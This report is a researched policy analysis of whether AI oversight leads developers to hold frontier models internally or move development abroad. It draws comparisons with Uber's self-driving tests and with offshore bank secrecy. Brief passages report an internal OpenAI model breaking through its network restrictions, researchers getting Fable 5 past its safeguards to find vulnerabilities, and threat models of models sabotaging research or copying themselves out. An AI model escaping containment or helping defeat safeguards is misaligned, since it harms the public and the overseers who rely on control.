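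Axios named none of the employees. The number of sources suggests the worry is common, though it does not show how many people favour each option. OpenAI's own figures support the claim that better models exist inside the companies. The claim that the companies cannot control these models depends more on the anonymous accounts, but it also has some support. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network restrictions.

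OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed pretraining of one recent model to improve security. Neither company said it had decided to stop releasing frontier models.

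The employees were worried about control of the models and feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. In their account, profit is a reason to release a model and safety is a reason to keep it inside. If the companies ended public releases for the employees' reasons, an overseer would see less of the frontier, but oversight would not have caused the change.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

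The clearest case of a government interrupting access began on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government issued an export-control directive requiring the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

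The order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). US export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order could apply to foreign employees in San Francisco.

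The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one instance the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Officials at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed they were extremely strong.

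On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but the Commerce Department's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. In the meantime, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

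Anthropic did not say in its two statements whether American employees continued to use the models. The directive, as the company described it, applied to foreign nationals and did not order anyone to stop training or delete the models. American staff could therefore lawfully have kept working with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the public had neither. *Beware delaying public deployment* says the order may also have delayed internal use but did not delay development. The order therefore widened the gap between internal and public access for eighteen days, though probably by less than if foreign staff had also kept their access.

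Oversight clearly caused this interruption, but the case only partly fits the displacement story. Anthropic did not choose to keep the models inside, and it put them back on the market as soon as the government let it. By November OpenAI was comparing its new models with Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic had kept releasing successors. An order that lasted less than three weeks cannot show what developers would do under a similar permanent rule. Anthropic warned that if the government applied this standard to the whole industry, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was complaining about an order against itself, but if it was right, developers might keep training models they could not sell.

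The effect on visibility was also mixed. Researchers, journalists and ordinary users lost the chance to test the two models, but the US government gained promises of earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing capacity for its own tests. Anthropic says the promises build partly on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so they cannot all be attributed to the order.

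OpenAI went through a milder version of this at about the same time. DW reports that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI scaled back the launch, according to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026). By mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol was competing openly with Fable 5.

### What the record supports

The best-documented reason developers keep a model inside is that they fear outsiders might misuse it or the model itself might do harm. Anthropic restricted the Mythos models because of their value to attackers, and released Fable 5 once it had built stronger safeguards. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after poor safety results. These explanations come mostly from the companies or their employees, and a company may prefer to call a commercial delay a safety measure. But both companies gave up revenue from a model that was close to being a product,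 which makes their explanations more credible.

Protecting models from theft is a weaker explanation. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* grants that keeping a model secret offers some protection, since thieves may not know it exists. But thieves can steal a model as soon as it is trained, even if the company never releases it. Anthropic's delay to pretraining fits that reasoning better than a delay to release would, because it postponed the creation of a model that thieves could steal.

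Developers' practice of keeping information from rivals is well documented. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that developers usually guard figures like OpenAI's perplexity scores as trade secrets, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Withholding a model so that rivals cannot study it or train their own models on its answers goes a step further. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that developers would start to do this as competition intensified, but none of the cases here shows that one has.

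Computing cost has affected who gets a model and at what price. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by usage because it feared running short of computing capacity. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, says competition, mainly from GPT-5.6 Sol, made that plan untenable. From 20 July, the company included the model in its more expensive subscriptions. The public could have bought access even under the original plan, so this was never a case of withholding the model.

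Stix and colleagues put the most stress on a model's value for AI research. A company that could automate its researchers' work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the revenue from selling the model might then look small. They also point to Safe Superintelligence, which has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, it will keep every earlier model inside the company.

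The large developers have not behaved this way so far. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI sold it anyway, with more monitoring and stricter filters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that many employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model. A company can use a model for its own research and sell it too. The research motive explains non-release only if sharing the model would cost the company more than it earned.

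Avoiding oversight is not among the incentives that Stix and colleagues list, and it has no documented case behind it.

| Case | What happened | Reason on record | Did an overseer cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | OpenAI kept it inside for six months | Stix and colleagues report the delay but no reason | No sign of it; today's frontier AI laws did not exist |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic used it inside, then shared it with selected partners | Risk that attackers would misuse it | No; Anthropic held it back voluntarily |
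| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the release | Worse results in safety tests | No documented role |
| Models behind the 2026 mathematics results | Both companies used them before any release | None for these models in particular; Mills's sources describe general trouble making such models safe | No documented role |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic switched them off for all customers | US export-control directive | Yes |
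| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI limited the launch | US government request | Yes |

The mathematics models may be unreleased simply because they are still being tested. One way OpenAI evaluates its models is by giving them open problems, so a model may solve some of them before testing is finished.

A company that kept a model inside to avoid oversight would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of such announcements is weaker evidence against this motive than against the others. OpenAI held GPT-4 back when it had no frontier AI law to avoid, and the delays of 2026 were not obviously longer. This is weak evidence that stricter oversight has not become a major cause, since we might otherwise expect delays to have grown as the rules arrived. A handful of cases cannot rule out a small effect.

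### Do release gates widen the gap?

A release gate is a rule or decision that keeps a model from the public until it passes some check. The case against release gates begins with the claim, which METR made in January 2025, that a model can do harm before release. Someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue aims nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. A safety test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR still regards such tests as necessary, and it does not claim that they widen the gap between internal and public models. It wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before staff start using a model widely.

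*Beware delaying public deployment* adds that a rule requiring approval before release usually doesn't restrict training or internal use. If so, a developer that has to wait four months for permission to sell a model can spend those months using it to build its successor. The essay's main concern is a model that can do AI research by itself. Such a model could shape its successor's goals, so the successor could already have a problem by the time anyone considered releasing it.

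Suppose a gate delays every release by *d* months, while the company's best internal model improves by *r* points a month on some scale of capability. The public is always *d* months behind, so the gap in capability is *r* × *d* points. If *r* and *d* stay constant, so does the gap. If AI systems begin to do much of the research and *r* doubles, the same delay produces a gap twice as large. The gap also grows if each new model takes longer to clear the gate than the last one did.

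The argument also depends on a larger gap between internal and public models being harmful. The essay argues that it gives society less time to understand and respond to new capabilities, concentrates power among the few people with access, and deprives outside researchers of a tool for making AI safer. Sharing a model with selected partners, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, provides some of the benefits of public release but, according to the essay, misses most of them. The essay concludes that overseers shouldn't delay release unless they also slow development and internal use.

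The claim that gates leave internal work alone fits some of the essay's examples better than others. It fits the June directive, which stopped public access while development continued. The essay also lists the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as measures that have delayed or could delay releases, but it gives no case of any of them delaying a model. The two state laws require reports rather than approval, so a company that already writes such reports should lose little time. Their quarterly summaries also cover internal use, so a company avoids less oversight by keeping a model inside.

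Liability is another of the essay's examples. If developers had to pay for serious harm caused by their models, they might delay release while using the models freely inside the company, because internal use does no direct harm to the public. The incentive is plausible, but its size would depend on the courts and on whether developers would be liable for a model that broke out of their test environment.

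Misuse is the hardest objection for opponents of gates to answer, because public release gives a strong model to criminals as well as researchers. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces the danger in the short run, and that the best defence might even be to keep defenders' models well ahead of attackers'. But it doubts that companies could stick to such a costly strategy, and warns that a sudden jump in public capability could leave society less prepared than a series of small steps. It concludes that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, though this depends on its view that Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

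Release also helps other developers, who can use a strong model for their own research or train on its answers. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, since it could speed up the whole field. Its guess is that the benefits are greater, but its view of the policies it criticises is far from confident. It also acknowledges that delaying release could delay internal use and development. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 suggests this is possible, since the company stopped training and evaluation as well as holding back a product.

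### The pull towards release

Even so, developers have strong reasons to sell their best models, and in 2026 they mostly did. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it gave up on GPT-6.1 Astra, and charged 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. It released the model despite rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to InfoCity. That rating could have given OpenAI a reason to keep the model internal if it had wanted one.

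Developers need revenue because training is expensive, and their customers can leave. Kitson describes American firms moving to cheaper Chinese models that they can download and run themselves. The head of the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek to cut costs. A developer that stopped releasing new models would have to fund its research while its customers compared its ageing products with newer ones.

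Now that Anthropic is a public company, it also has shareholders to consider. According to thezvi, it told investors in its offering document that its chief executive's call to pace frontier AI development did not describe its own development or release timelines.

Users also find things that a company's testers miss. Anthropic, government bodies and outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic still had to train a new classifier after the Amazon report. When it brought the model back, it invited security researchers to report any further weaknesses. A company can recruit more testers for an unreleased model, but it can't easily reproduce the range of things millions of people will try.

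These pressures do more to keep developers releasing models than to close the gap between their released and internal models. To keep its customers, a developer has to sell something better than its rivals sell, but not necessarily its best model. If its rivals also hold back their best models, it can keep a stronger one inside and still lead the market. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone while limiting Mythos 5 to trusted partners, and OpenAI apparently already had a better model when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

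## Has AI development moved abroad to escape oversight?

There is no documented case of a frontier developer moving its work abroad to escape safety oversight. Chinese companies have moved training runs to Southeast Asia, and some Chinese start-ups have moved to Singapore, but they were responding to rules on chips, investment and capital. Their experience shows that training can move within months, and that a government can often still reach a company that has left, through its people, chip supply or customers.

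### What a company can move

A developer can move its registration, staff, training runs or sales abroad without moving the others.

A company's registration is the easiest part to move and usually matters least. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all have holding companies in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*, but their engineers work elsewhere. A new registration may change which company law applies, but an overseer can still visit the same offices and question the same people.

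Moving staff has a larger effect, because a regulator can compel testimony much more easily from people on its own territory than from people abroad. An employee who has emigrated may also lose the protection of the old country's whistleblower law.

When a company moves a training run abroad, the home overseer's inspectors have no right to enter the data centre, and the records of power use that might reveal an undeclared run belong to a foreign operator. But the company's managers, code and test results may all stay at home, so an overseer who can demand company records loses much less than one who relies on watching the hardware.

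A company that only stops selling in a country has not moved its development. An overseer would lose the most if the company's staff and training runs both left the country.

### Chinese training runs on rented chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance steadily increased their AI training in Southeast Asia after the restriction (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, The Irish Times, 2025). The companies usually leased data centres from non-Chinese owners. US rules barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but they did not stop an operator in Singapore from buying the chips and renting out access, as Jacobs explains in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.

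The Biden administration had written the AI Diffusion Rule to close this gap, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the department also warned that it would treat training on behalf of Chinese companies as a possible sign of military use. Renting was therefore legal but carried some risk for the data centres.

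The companies seem to have moved only what they needed to. DeepSeek had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the bans and kept training in China. Chinese law also stops companies from taking private data out of the country, so when a Chinese client wants a model trained on its own data, that work stays in China.

By late 2026, Tencent had a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. ByteDance and Alibaba were pursuing similar long-term leases.

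US officials wanted to deny Chinese companies computing power and were not asking to inspect Alibaba's models, so none of this was an escape from safety oversight. But the case shows that a company can train a model in one country while its staff, owners and most of its customers remain in another. A developer that wanted to avoid a safety inspector could use the same arrangement.

#### The November 2026 rule

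The US government closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters should also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. The government may therefore also learn more about rented computing.

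The threshold is low. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which New York's and California's safety laws begin to apply. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one training run across several small sites. It might still be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites for smaller experiments.

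On 12 November, before the government announced the rule, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad because they expected new curbs. Later that month Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

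It is too early to tell how much Chinese training the rule will stop. Some companies may turn to Chinese chips or to smuggling, and both would be harder for US officials to track than a lease. But the rule shows that moving a training run has limits, because the Chinese companies that got around a ban on buying chips by renting them still depended on a supply that the US government could cut off.

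### Manus and the limits of a new address

Manus, which sells an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding, moved both its registration and its operations. In May 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for the company. Two months later Manus closed its offices in China, laid off dozens of employees and moved to Singapore, according to Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The move let its parent company avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Manus had not asked Chinese regulators for approval.

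Meta bought the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation within days. In March 2026 Chinese regulators summoned the two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. In April China ordered the parties to undo the sale.

At first it was unclear how China could undo an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, especially since Manus's staff had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices. But Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

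Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, wrote that regulators now look beyond where a company is incorporated and may also consider where its technology came from, where the core research took place, and the nationality and location of its founders. On that view, a company that developed its technology in China cannot escape Chinese jurisdiction by incorporating in Singapore.

The founders' presence in China probably mattered as much as the legal theory. A government unwilling to stop executives from travelling would have had less leverage. The dispute concerned who would own the technology, and neither government had asked to test Manus's agent for safety. The case is therefore evidence of the state's reach, but it offers very little evidence of how companies respond to audits.

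### Founders leave while holding companies return

China tightened its controls after the Manus affair. It told AI companies to seek permission before raising Western money and banned the export of some AI technology, including frontier models and source code. Founders have kept leaving, though more discreetly, according to the Hindustan Times article *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. Some use "hybrid" structures in which only some of the founders are Chinese citizens. Others arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, so they have no Chinese company to move.

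These start-ups move mainly for money. One in Singapore, which makes software that reads text in images, believes it would be worth ten to fifteen times more in America than in China. Contractors in Chengdu do most of its engineering, so an overseer couldn't tell from the company's address where most of the work is done.

But the controls also seem to be keeping some people away. Several new arrivals in Singapore said they would not return to China, citing reports that it had extended travel restrictions to the relatives of AI researchers and executives. Of the Chinese evidence, this comes closest to supporting the claim that harsh oversight drives work away. However, it rests on a few anonymous remarks, and restricting relatives' travel is far harsher than anything in European or US safety laws.

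Other companies are moving their registration in the opposite direction. China's securities regulator signalled that companies with foreign holding structures could find it harder to list their shares. StepFun, a Chinese model developer, then began to dissolve its foreign structure, and Moonshot AI talked to its lawyers about doing the same. According to The Decoder, dissolving such a structure takes six to twelve months and could make it harder to raise money from foreign investors.

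Moonshot also shows that a company's registration and computing can move in different directions. It considered bringing its registration home to help it list on the stock market. Meanwhile, because it could not import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it held talks about renting at least 8,000 of them in Europe to run its models for users, according to Tom's Hardware. Safety rules had no apparent part in either decision.

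### Uber's move from California to Arizona

Driverless cars are a closer parallel, because Uber left a state that demanded safety information for one that did not. In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber argued it didn't need one because a safety driver sat in every car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registration of 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona the next day, according to *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016).

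Arizona required no special permit. According to Automotive Fleet, its governor, Doug Ducey, said the state welcomed Uber's self-driving cars "with open arms and wide open roads" and criticised California's bureaucracy. An Uber spokesperson thanked him for his support in a statement to CNNMoney (*Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*, 2016).

Fortune cautioned that Uber already operated in Arizona and might have planned to test there anyway. But the cars left a day after California revoked their registration, so the dispute almost certainly determined when they moved.

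On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the safety operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

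According to the report, California required a company to apply for a permit, train its operators and first test its cars in controlled conditions. The company then had to report crashes and, once a year, how often the operator or the software had switched off the self-driving system. Officials could demand more documents before approving an application.

When Uber arrived, Arizona required only that someone be able to direct the car if necessary. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor signed an order requiring companies to send a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside, but the state had no process for checking those statements. Uber never sent one because it always had an operator in the car.

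Uber had meanwhile disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was on, to avoid interference between their radars. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Both decisions mattered greatly to safety, but Arizona had no application process through which it would have learned of them.

California might also have missed these problems, because the requirements that the NTSB describes cover operator training but do not clearly include crew size or the status of the manufacturer's brakes. The NTSB also notes that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules improved safety. Critics warned that California's count of disengagements could encourage a company to leave its software in control when the operator should take over.

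Even so, California's stricter rules did not drive the industry away. By January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for tests with an operator on board, although Arizona next door required none. The federal government relied on voluntary safety reports, and only 16 developers had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report. These figures are an imperfect comparison, because a company with a Californian permit could do much of its testing elsewhere. California lost oversight of the cars that Uber moved, but it still had filings from far more developers than the voluntary federal scheme did.

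Voluntary oversight worked better in Pennsylvania. After the crash, the state published testing guidance and let companies choose whether to apply for a permit. All six companies testing there applied, including Uber, and officials asked each for more information before granting the permit. The state told investigators that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval. That incentive would be weaker for an AI model that the public never learns about.

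### Threats to leave

Companies threaten to leave more often than they leave. On 24 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, Altman had also said he had heard the draft would be "pulled back", so he may have expected lawmakers to soften it.

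Some members of the European Parliament treated the remark as pressure. Kim van Sparrentak, who worked on the AI Act, said that American companies would not blackmail legislators. The Decoder (2023) wrote that OpenAI would obviously not leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. The Act became law in 2024, and OpenAI still sells its products in the EU.

Altman's threat was also about sales. OpenAI trained its models in the United States, so leaving Europe would have cut off European customers without moving any research. Lawmakers who hear such a threat should ask which of the company's activities would leave.

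The argument over California's SB 1047 was about whether development itself would move. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, in a letter that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill would apply to any company that did business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

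Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the predictions about its effects were never tested. California passed the milder SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence against Kwon's prediction, because SB 53 requires no outside audits and its few reporting requirements give companies little reason to leave.

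Wiener's answer also depends on a company's need for Californian customers. It works well against a company that moves its office to Texas but still sells to Californians, and less well against one that moves a research project abroad and sells nothing based on it.

#### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have carried out one kind of threat, to withhold particular products. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its upcoming models that handle images as well as text in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Apple held back a set of AI features for its phones in the EU, citing the bloc's competition law for digital platforms, but launched them there in 2025.

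Neither company was objecting mainly to AI safety rules. Meta's dispute was chiefly about using Europeans' data for training. Both cases were market withdrawals, so they show that regulation can affect where a company launches, but they provide little evidence about where it does its research.

### What holds frontier developers in place

Governments have the most legal leverage over developers that need to sell in their markets. The EU AI Act applies to a company that puts a model on the EU market, even if it has no office there. A provider based elsewhere generally has to appoint a representative in the EU, and the European Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw a model. An American developer that moved its laboratories to Singapore would still have these duties if it kept selling in the EU. It would also remain subject to New York's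 law for models it offered in that state.

Regulators have less hold over a company that earns little in their market. Alibaba lets developers download its open Qwen models for free. A regulator could order the company to stop offering a model but could not recall the copies people already have. A small country also has less bargaining power than the EU.

A developer that moved a model abroad and kept it internal would be mostly beyond the reach of these laws. New York's law would probably not cover a model a company trained and used only in Singapore, and the EU would have no sale on which to base its authority. Governments could still use the company's other products as leverage, but only if they wrote their rules to cover everything the company develops.

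American export rules on chips give developers a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to The Vanguard USA, it exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. An American developer can therefore rent or build computing capacity in those countries fairly easily, but might lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to one of them.

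American developers also have a financial reason to stay, because they already have access to the investors Chinese founders want to reach. Those founders envied Anthropic's record-breaking share offering in November 2026. Moving staff would be difficult too. Manus could relocate after laying off dozens of people, but a frontier developer employs thousands, and its rivals would gladly hire anyone who refused to go. The largest training runs also need huge data centres with enough electricity, which take years to build.

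The US government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, and it could presumably also use similar powers to stop a developer from taking a model abroad. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule of November 2026 deletes the AI Diffusion Rule's standing restrictions on exporting the weights of advanced models. The government never enforced those restrictions, so the practical change is small, but developers now face one less potential obstacle to copying their best models to foreign data centres.

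Companies that rent computing no longer have to spend years building a data centre abroad before they can train AI there, so hardware does less to keep development at home. Industry executives think Malaysia could become the world's second-largest data-centre hub after Virginia, largely because of Chinese demand, according to *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia* on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới.

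The restrictions on Chinese companies may now make that capacity more attractive to American ones. After the November rule, Asian data centres with unused chips began looking for customers in the United States. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. That was still far above the $4.55 charged a year earlier, so there was no glut. If American developers rent this capacity, some frontier training could move to Asia because chips are available there.

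Such a move would not count as displacement, because oversight of the developers would not have caused it. But it could still leave American overseers with less information about the hardware. Host countries might make up for some of that loss. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, though no one could tell from those figures alone what was being trained.

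### Has anyone measured relocation?

No published study appears to measure how much AI development has moved because of safety rules. The laws are very new, and a company that began planning a move when California or New York passed its law might not have finished moving yet.

The usual before-and-after comparison would also be difficult. Researchers would need a group of similar companies that the rules did not affect, but there are only a few frontier developers, and most sell in the same markets. Chip prices, export controls and electricity supply have all changed at the same time as the safety laws. If a developer opened a large data centre in Malaysia next year, researchers could not easily tell how much of the decision was due to California's reporting duties and how much to cheap computing.

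A useful study would have to record registration, staff, training and sales separately. A count of headquarters would have missed Alibaba's and ByteDance's training in Southeast Asia, and would have included StepFun's return to Chinese registration as a move of its development. The best data would show where each large training run took place before and after a rule took effect, and where the people directing it worked. Developers have that information, but none of the laws in force clearly requires them to report it.

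## What happened when finance and nuclear programmes faced stricter oversight?

Economists have measured displacement in finance far better than anyone has in AI. When tax havens agreed to share bank information, some depositors moved their money to havens that had not. When US securities law became stricter, several hundred small companies stopped publishing accounts while their shares kept trading. When banks came under tighter rules, lenders outside those rules took over much of the mortgage market. In the first two cases, though, most of the depositors and companies that could have left stayed.

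There are no comparable statistics for nuclear inspection. Inspectors can miss a lot when they visit only declared sites, as they did with Iraq's secret programme, and they can quickly lose access when relations with a government collapse, as happened in Iran.

### Bank secrecy after 2009

French banks automatically report their customers' investment income to the French tax authorities, so customers have little chance of hiding it. Swiss banks used to report nothing, so France had to rely on residents with Swiss accounts to declare that income honestly.

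*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) evaluates a G20 crackdown on tax havens. In April 2009 the G20 countries told each haven to sign at least twelve treaties on exchanging bank information or face economic sanctions. All the havens agreed within five days, and they signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which counted toward the twelve but didn't help any country that was losing tax revenue.

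The treaties were weak because a tax authority had to name a taxpayer and show a well-documented suspicion, and could not ask for a list of all its residents with accounts. The United States made only 894 requests under its treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Officials asking about an internal AI model face the same difficulty.

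#### How much money moved

The Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from central banks, gave Johannesen and Zucman confidential figures on deposits in 13 havens. The figures showed how much the residents of each country held in each haven, every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. The two economists could therefore compare French deposits in Switzerland before and after the French–Swiss treaty with deposits where no treaty existed. Their basic equation was

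log(Dᵢⱼq) = α + β × Signedᵢⱼq + γᵢⱼ + θq + εᵢⱼq

Here D is the amount that residents of country *i* hold in haven *j* in quarter *q*, and Signed equals 1 once the two have a treaty. The term γ accounts for permanent features of each pair, such as distance, and θ accounts for anything that affected every pair in a given quarter, such as the financial crisis. ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The estimate of β was about −0.116, which means a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%.

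Tax evaders probably reacted more strongly than this, because companies that aren't evading tax own some of the deposits. If evaders own a share *s* of the deposits, their response is roughly β/*s*. Johannesen and Zucman assume that *s* is about half, which implies that evaders' deposits fell by around 22%. Even on that assumption, most of the evaders' money stayed where it was.

Little of the money that moved seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with that country. It had no detectable effect on their deposits in havens that had one. The rise was 1.8% in havens that had no treaty and were also outside an EU scheme for taxing European depositors' interest. Total haven deposits stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but money shifted between havens.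 Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

A rough calculation from their estimates indicates how much of the money may have moved to other havens. Suppose France signs a treaty with a haven that holds a tenth of all French offshore deposits. In the version of the equation that weights treaties by the deposits they cover, that haven loses about 14% of its French deposits, or 1.4% of the French offshore total. Deposits in the other havens rise by about 1.2% on average, which adds back roughly 1.1% of the total. On these figures, about four-fifths of the money that left the first haven reappeared in others, though the estimates are too imprecise to be confident of that proportion.

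Johannesen and Zucman tested whether something other than the treaties could explain the pattern. Countries had not signed treaties mainly with havens where their residents' deposits were already falling. The treaties also had no effect on deposits that banks hold with one another, which play no part in personal tax evasion but would have fallen if a haven's business had declined overall.

In one case, after France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009, someone secretly recorded one of the richest people in France discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. He thought it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. The money returned to France only after the recordings became public.

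#### Did tax authorities see less?

The study measures where deposits went, so it doesn't directly show what tax authorities learned. Before the treaty, France could obtain almost nothing about Swiss accounts. Afterwards, it could at least ask about the roughly nine-tenths of deposits that stayed. The money that moved to Singapore had been just as hidden in Switzerland, so its move reduced what France gained from the treaty but didn't leave France less informed than before.

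There is also little sign that depositors left their money in place and declared more of the income from it. European residents with Swiss accounts could choose to declare their interest to their own tax authority. Only about 10–20% of the interest was declared, and the share rose no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than in those that had not. The data don't show what happened in other havens. They also record only the immediate owner of an account, so a French deposit held through a Panamanian shell company counts as Panamanian. Nearly a quarter of all deposits in havens belonged on paper to owners in other havens, and Johannesen and Zucman calculate that this money may have responded to the treaties much more strongly than the rest.

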